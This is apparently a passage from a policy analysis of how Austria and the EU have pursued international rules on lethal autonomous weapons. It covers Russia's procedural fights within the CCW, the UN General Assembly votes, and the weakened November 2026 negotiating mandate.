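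The Act's preamble bases the exclusion partly on member states' responsibility for national security. It also calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. That is an argument for settling the matter internationally, and it leaves the EU's position on a treaty as its main way to influence the rules. Finabel (2026), a Brussels organisation through which European armies cooperate, observes that the EU has sought to increase its investment in military AI while the international community has fallen behind in creating binding law.

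### The dispute over the EU's right to speak

In November 2026, the EU had to defend its right to present even its agreed line. All 27 member states are parties to the CCW, but the EU itself is only an observer, and has been since the first review conference in 1995. As Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported, Russia used two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, on mines, booby traps and explosive remnants of war, to demand new limits on observers. It set three conditions for letting the meetings proceed:

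- observers would speak only in a single segment at the end of the day;
- they would speak "in a non-politicised manner";
- if any state party complained of a breach, the whole segment "will be stopped".

The conditions would have applied to campaign groups and other observers too, but Russia's complaint was about the EU, which it accused of abusing its status to "politicise the discussion". The EU regularly uses CCW meetings to condemn the war in Ukraine. In its 2025 working paper, it condemns Russia "in the strongest possible terms" and accuses it of blocking discussion of mines and incendiary weapons. Some of the paper, such as the call for a ceasefire, goes well beyond the convention, but the EU also criticises Russia's use of mines and other explosive weapons against civilians, which is clearly within the CCW's scope. A rule against "politicised" remarks would let Russia object to both.

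Ireland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, replied on behalf of the member states that Russia was in effect demanding "a prospective veto" on observers' remarks. Germany and other member states argued that giving a single delegation the power to close the segment would "upend the powers" of whoever was presiding. Panama and the United States also objected, and the United Kingdom complained that an end-of-day slot for observers "implies that they have nothing to add". Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

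Russia had tried something similar at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2024, where it wanted each non-governmental observer to speak only once, after the states had finished with every substantive item, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. The parties then met informally, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) records. The following year's meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* adds that it had been difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference, unsurprisingly after so many procedural fights.

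When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda as well. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described this as a dispute over observer rights. The delay took time from a conference of only five days but did not prevent a debate on autonomous weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority backed the proposal for a protocol earlier in the week, before bargaining over the text began.

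If the EU had lost the floor, any member state could still have read out the joint statement from its own seat, as Ireland in effect did when it answered Russia. The EU's choice of forum is a greater problem. The agreed line commits the 27 member states to seeking an instrument in the CCW, where Russia can stop a debate by withholding its consent. Russia cannot do this in the General Assembly, where a 2011 resolution also lets the EU speak among the major groups of states.

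## How has Austria tried to move its partners, and with what result?

Austria has built its coalition mostly outside the European Union. It wrote texts with countries from several continents and a few EU allies, mainly Belgium and Ireland, without waiting for all 27 EU governments to agree, and then asked other states to support them. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for moving to negotiations. But a mandate to negotiate a treaty in the CCW also needed Russian and American consent, which Austria did not get.

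### A method from earlier campaigns

The Foreign Ministry had worked this way before. In a written answer to parliament, Schallenberg (2023) recalled a pledge on nuclear weapons that his ministry had started in 2015. It won support from 130 states, and negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty followed. The ministry's 2019 Vienna conference on explosive weapons in populated areas led to talks on a political declaration, which 83 states signed in Dublin in 2022. Both campaigns began with something governments could easily join, but only the first ended in a treaty.

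On autonomous weapons, Austria's equivalent of the pledge was a joint statement by 70 states in the First Committee in 2022. Schallenberg wrote that his ministry had initiated, drafted, coordinated and presented it. The states agreed that these weapons needed international rules and limits and that humans must remain central to the use of force. A government could accept both points and still prefer a political declaration.

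Austria kept its more demanding ideas for a smaller group. A working paper by 23 states for the expert group set out elements for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others (Argentina, Austria and other states, 2022). Five of the 23 were EU members: Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Malta. Of the seven states that proposed a protocol in October 2026, all but Brazil were among the 23. Luxembourg moved closer to France and Germany and joined their more limited paper in March 2024.

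Austria also used other UN bodies. In September 2022 it worked with Panama in the Human Rights Council, which decides by majority, on a resolution about new military technology. According to Schallenberg, the text stated that a human must always decide whether to use force.

### Four resolutions and a conference

The first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, did little more than ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them the following year. As heise online pointed out, it gave nobody a mandate to negotiate. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who worked on the resolution, reports in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December with 152 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots (2024).

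While the Secretary-General was gathering governments' views, Austria held its own conference in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. About 1,000 people came, including representatives of technology companies, campaign groups and 144 states. Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued that human control requires a commander to be able to judge what the weapon can do in a particular situation, but not to understand every algorithm. He added that states should ban any weapon whose area and time of operation nobody can limit. His argument is close to Austria's own test.

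The conference ended with a summary that Kmentt read out as chair. Governments could not veto the summary, and it did not commit them to anything. Kmentt told heise online that the aim was to get the strongest possible report from the Secretary-General.

The Vienna conference was the last in a series, after conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago. According to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors, all five earlier hosts except Luxembourg, the only EU member among them, then sponsored Austria's 2024 resolution. Among other EU members, Belgium, Ireland and Malta sponsored the draft from the start, and Croatia and Cyprus joined later.

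The 2024 resolution went further than the first by arranging consultations in New York that were open to states outside the CCW. It received 166 votes, but 15 states abstained, including the five eastern EU members.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". Austria (2025) introduced the draft resolution on behalf of 22 states. Croatia and Cyprus were no longer among them, which left Belgium, Ireland and Malta as Austria's only EU co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, and abstentions fell to 7.

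The 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold reported that the First Committee passed it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Austria and its partners thus won more votes than the 156 that a weaker text had received at the same stage a year earlier.

Little is publicly known about how Austria negotiated the wording, so it is hard to know what it gave up to win these votes. The main requests in 2025 and 2026 were for "an instrument", without the words "legally binding", although Austria maintains that only a binding instrument is enough. EU ministers had accepted the word "instrument" in July 2026, so no EU government had to change its position to vote yes. Both texts also directed the work to the CCW, as France and Germany wanted. The 163 votes are therefore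 good evidence of support for negotiations, but weaker evidence of support for a treaty.

### How much Austria has lobbied inside the EU

There is very little public evidence that Austria has lobbied other EU governments on autonomous weapons. In February 2021, however, the lower house of its parliament told the government to raise awareness of the problem at European level and to help keep weapons without human control out of the European Defence Fund (Nationalrat, *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle*, 2021).

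Two years later, the deputy Petra Bayr and colleagues asked Schallenberg what he had done about both requests and what had come of his efforts. He replied with a list of UN speeches, working papers and international conferences, and wrote that media coverage of these meetings had helped raise international awareness. He mentioned disarmament initiatives within the EU only in general terms and did not describe any approach to another EU government about autonomous weapons. He added that the Defence Fund was not his ministry's responsibility.

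In the same letter, Schallenberg was more specific about human rights in digital technology, writing that the ministry had pressed since 2021 for the EU and its members to act more coherently on the subject. That suggests he would have mentioned a similar effort on autonomous weapons if there had been one. This is weak evidence, though, because EU governments discuss disarmament in closed Council working parties, and a minister may not want to describe those talks in public.

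Later statements from Vienna add little. The Nationalrat's resolution *Einsatz für eine internationale Regulierung von tödlichen autonomen Waffensystemen* (2024) asked the foreign minister to press for a binding instrument but did not mention the EU. Chancellor Christian Stocker welcomed that resolution in the Nationalrat (2025) and promised Austria would keep working internationally for rules. In June 2026 a motion in the Nationalrat (2026) called for a common Council position in favour of a comprehensive ban. The foreign affairs committee unanimously requested a united EU position, but only on 30 November, after the review conference had ended.

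### The set of elements and the two proposals

The expert group adopted its set of elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had introduced a first draft in 2024. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states in favour of using this text as a basis for negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 within a week at the March 2026 session, partly because a group of African states joined.

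The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that states discussed that March, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. As Austria wanted, this seems to cover a system whose sensors, software and munitions are in different places. But the group had agreed on the wording only provisionally, and some of the draft was dropped in the final week.

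In den Bosch presented the finished text to a preparatory meeting the following week, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* provides an automatic transcript of that meeting. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the law of war applies. It requires human judgement and control, with measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. In den Bosch called it a "monumental result" and said that each delegation had made difficult concessions.

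Austria was less pleased. Its delegate told the meeting that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text. Austria still called the text a solid basis and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that another round of discussion would not settle anything.

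Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate that could win broad support and preserve the September consensus, and China asked for one acceptable to all.

In October, as Løvold reported, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted a draft mandate. It specified no prohibitions but named the legal form and set a one-year deadline. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, circulated a draft that kept the protocol and allowed a second year. The table compares both drafts with the mandate the conference adopted on 21 November.

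| | Seven-state proposal | Schialer's proposal | Adopted mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |
| Result | Draft protocol in 2027 | Draft protocol by 2028 | Draft instrument, with a recommendation on its legal form |
| Legal form | Binding | Binding | Open |

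### Which words were lost in November

A clear majority at the review conference initially supported Schialer's version, and a dozen states wanted the shorter deadline. The bargaining took place in closed meetings, so the fullest public account is Løvold's reconstruction.

By Thursday evening, 19 November, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". Others wanted the new text mainly to clarify or codify existing law.

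On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to give way on its legal form. The text went through these versions:

1. a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could really explain, since the CCW is itself a framework;
2. a protocol;
3. an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol";
4. an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements";
5. at about two in the morning, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", which states would still "negotiate".

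Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If that was true, the majority could not have kept the word "negotiate" by making concessions on legal form, and it gained nothing by giving up the protocol.

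The American role is less clear. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible but does not link the United States to particular words. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents of binding rules and puts the number of supporters at around 100. Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

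The loss of "protocol" probably matters more than the loss of "negotiate". UN bodies have had mandates to "elaborate" treaties before, including the 2024 UN convention on cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative. But that mandate specified a convention, while the CCW's experts could spend two years on a text that turns out to be voluntary guidelines.

The new mandate still goes further than the old one. From 2024 to 2026 the group had to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, a phrase that the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* describes as "a carefully crafted formula". Now the group has to produce the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

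### Whether to leave the CCW

Meinl-Reisinger also called the result disappointing, saying that it did not reflect the urgency of the problem and that Austria had fought for a stronger mandate. She promised to continue but, in the remarks Al Bayan reported, did not say whether Austria would look for another forum. On 30 November she told the foreign affairs committee that the subject was already a core issue of Austrian foreign policy, according to APA-OTS. The committee asked her to work for a ban "especially" within the UN, which would allow her to use either the CCW or the General Assembly.

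Løvold concludes that states serious about these weapons will now have to use another forum. Under the new mandate, the experts need consensus to agree on a text, and the parties would need it again to adopt a protocol. Russia and the United States can therefore wait until 2028 and still refuse. Belgium, one of Austria's closest partners on the issue, had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the outcome an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

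By the time of the Vienna conference, the ICRC's chief legal officer and the head of Amnesty International had called for negotiations in the General Assembly, where a majority would be enough. But the 163 states that voted for the 2026 resolution were asking the CCW to negotiate, and many of them might not support a rival process. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and it would almost certainly stay away from such a process.

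Stop Killer Robots (2026) has pointed out that, under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol, and all states may attend. That would take 65 of the 128 parties, and by August 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But supporting negotiations is easier than forcing a conference on Russia and the United States. The conference would also have to adopt a protocol the way states adopted the convention in 1980, by consensus, so this route might only postpone a veto.

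When Austria introduced its 2025 resolution, it said it was deeply concerned that states were withdrawing from humanitarian disarmament treaties. That year Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the ban on anti-personnel mines, a treaty made outside the CCW. These five states would be unlikely to join a new treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had not signed.

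If Austria left the CCW in 2027, it would probably take few EU governments with it. Even its proposal for a protocol inside the CCW had only two other EU sponsors, Belgium and Ireland. Staying until 2028 would mean waiting two years while armies deploy more of these weapons. But if Russia or the United States then refused a protocol that most parties had helped to write, France and Germany would find it harder to argue that the CCW is the best place to get one.
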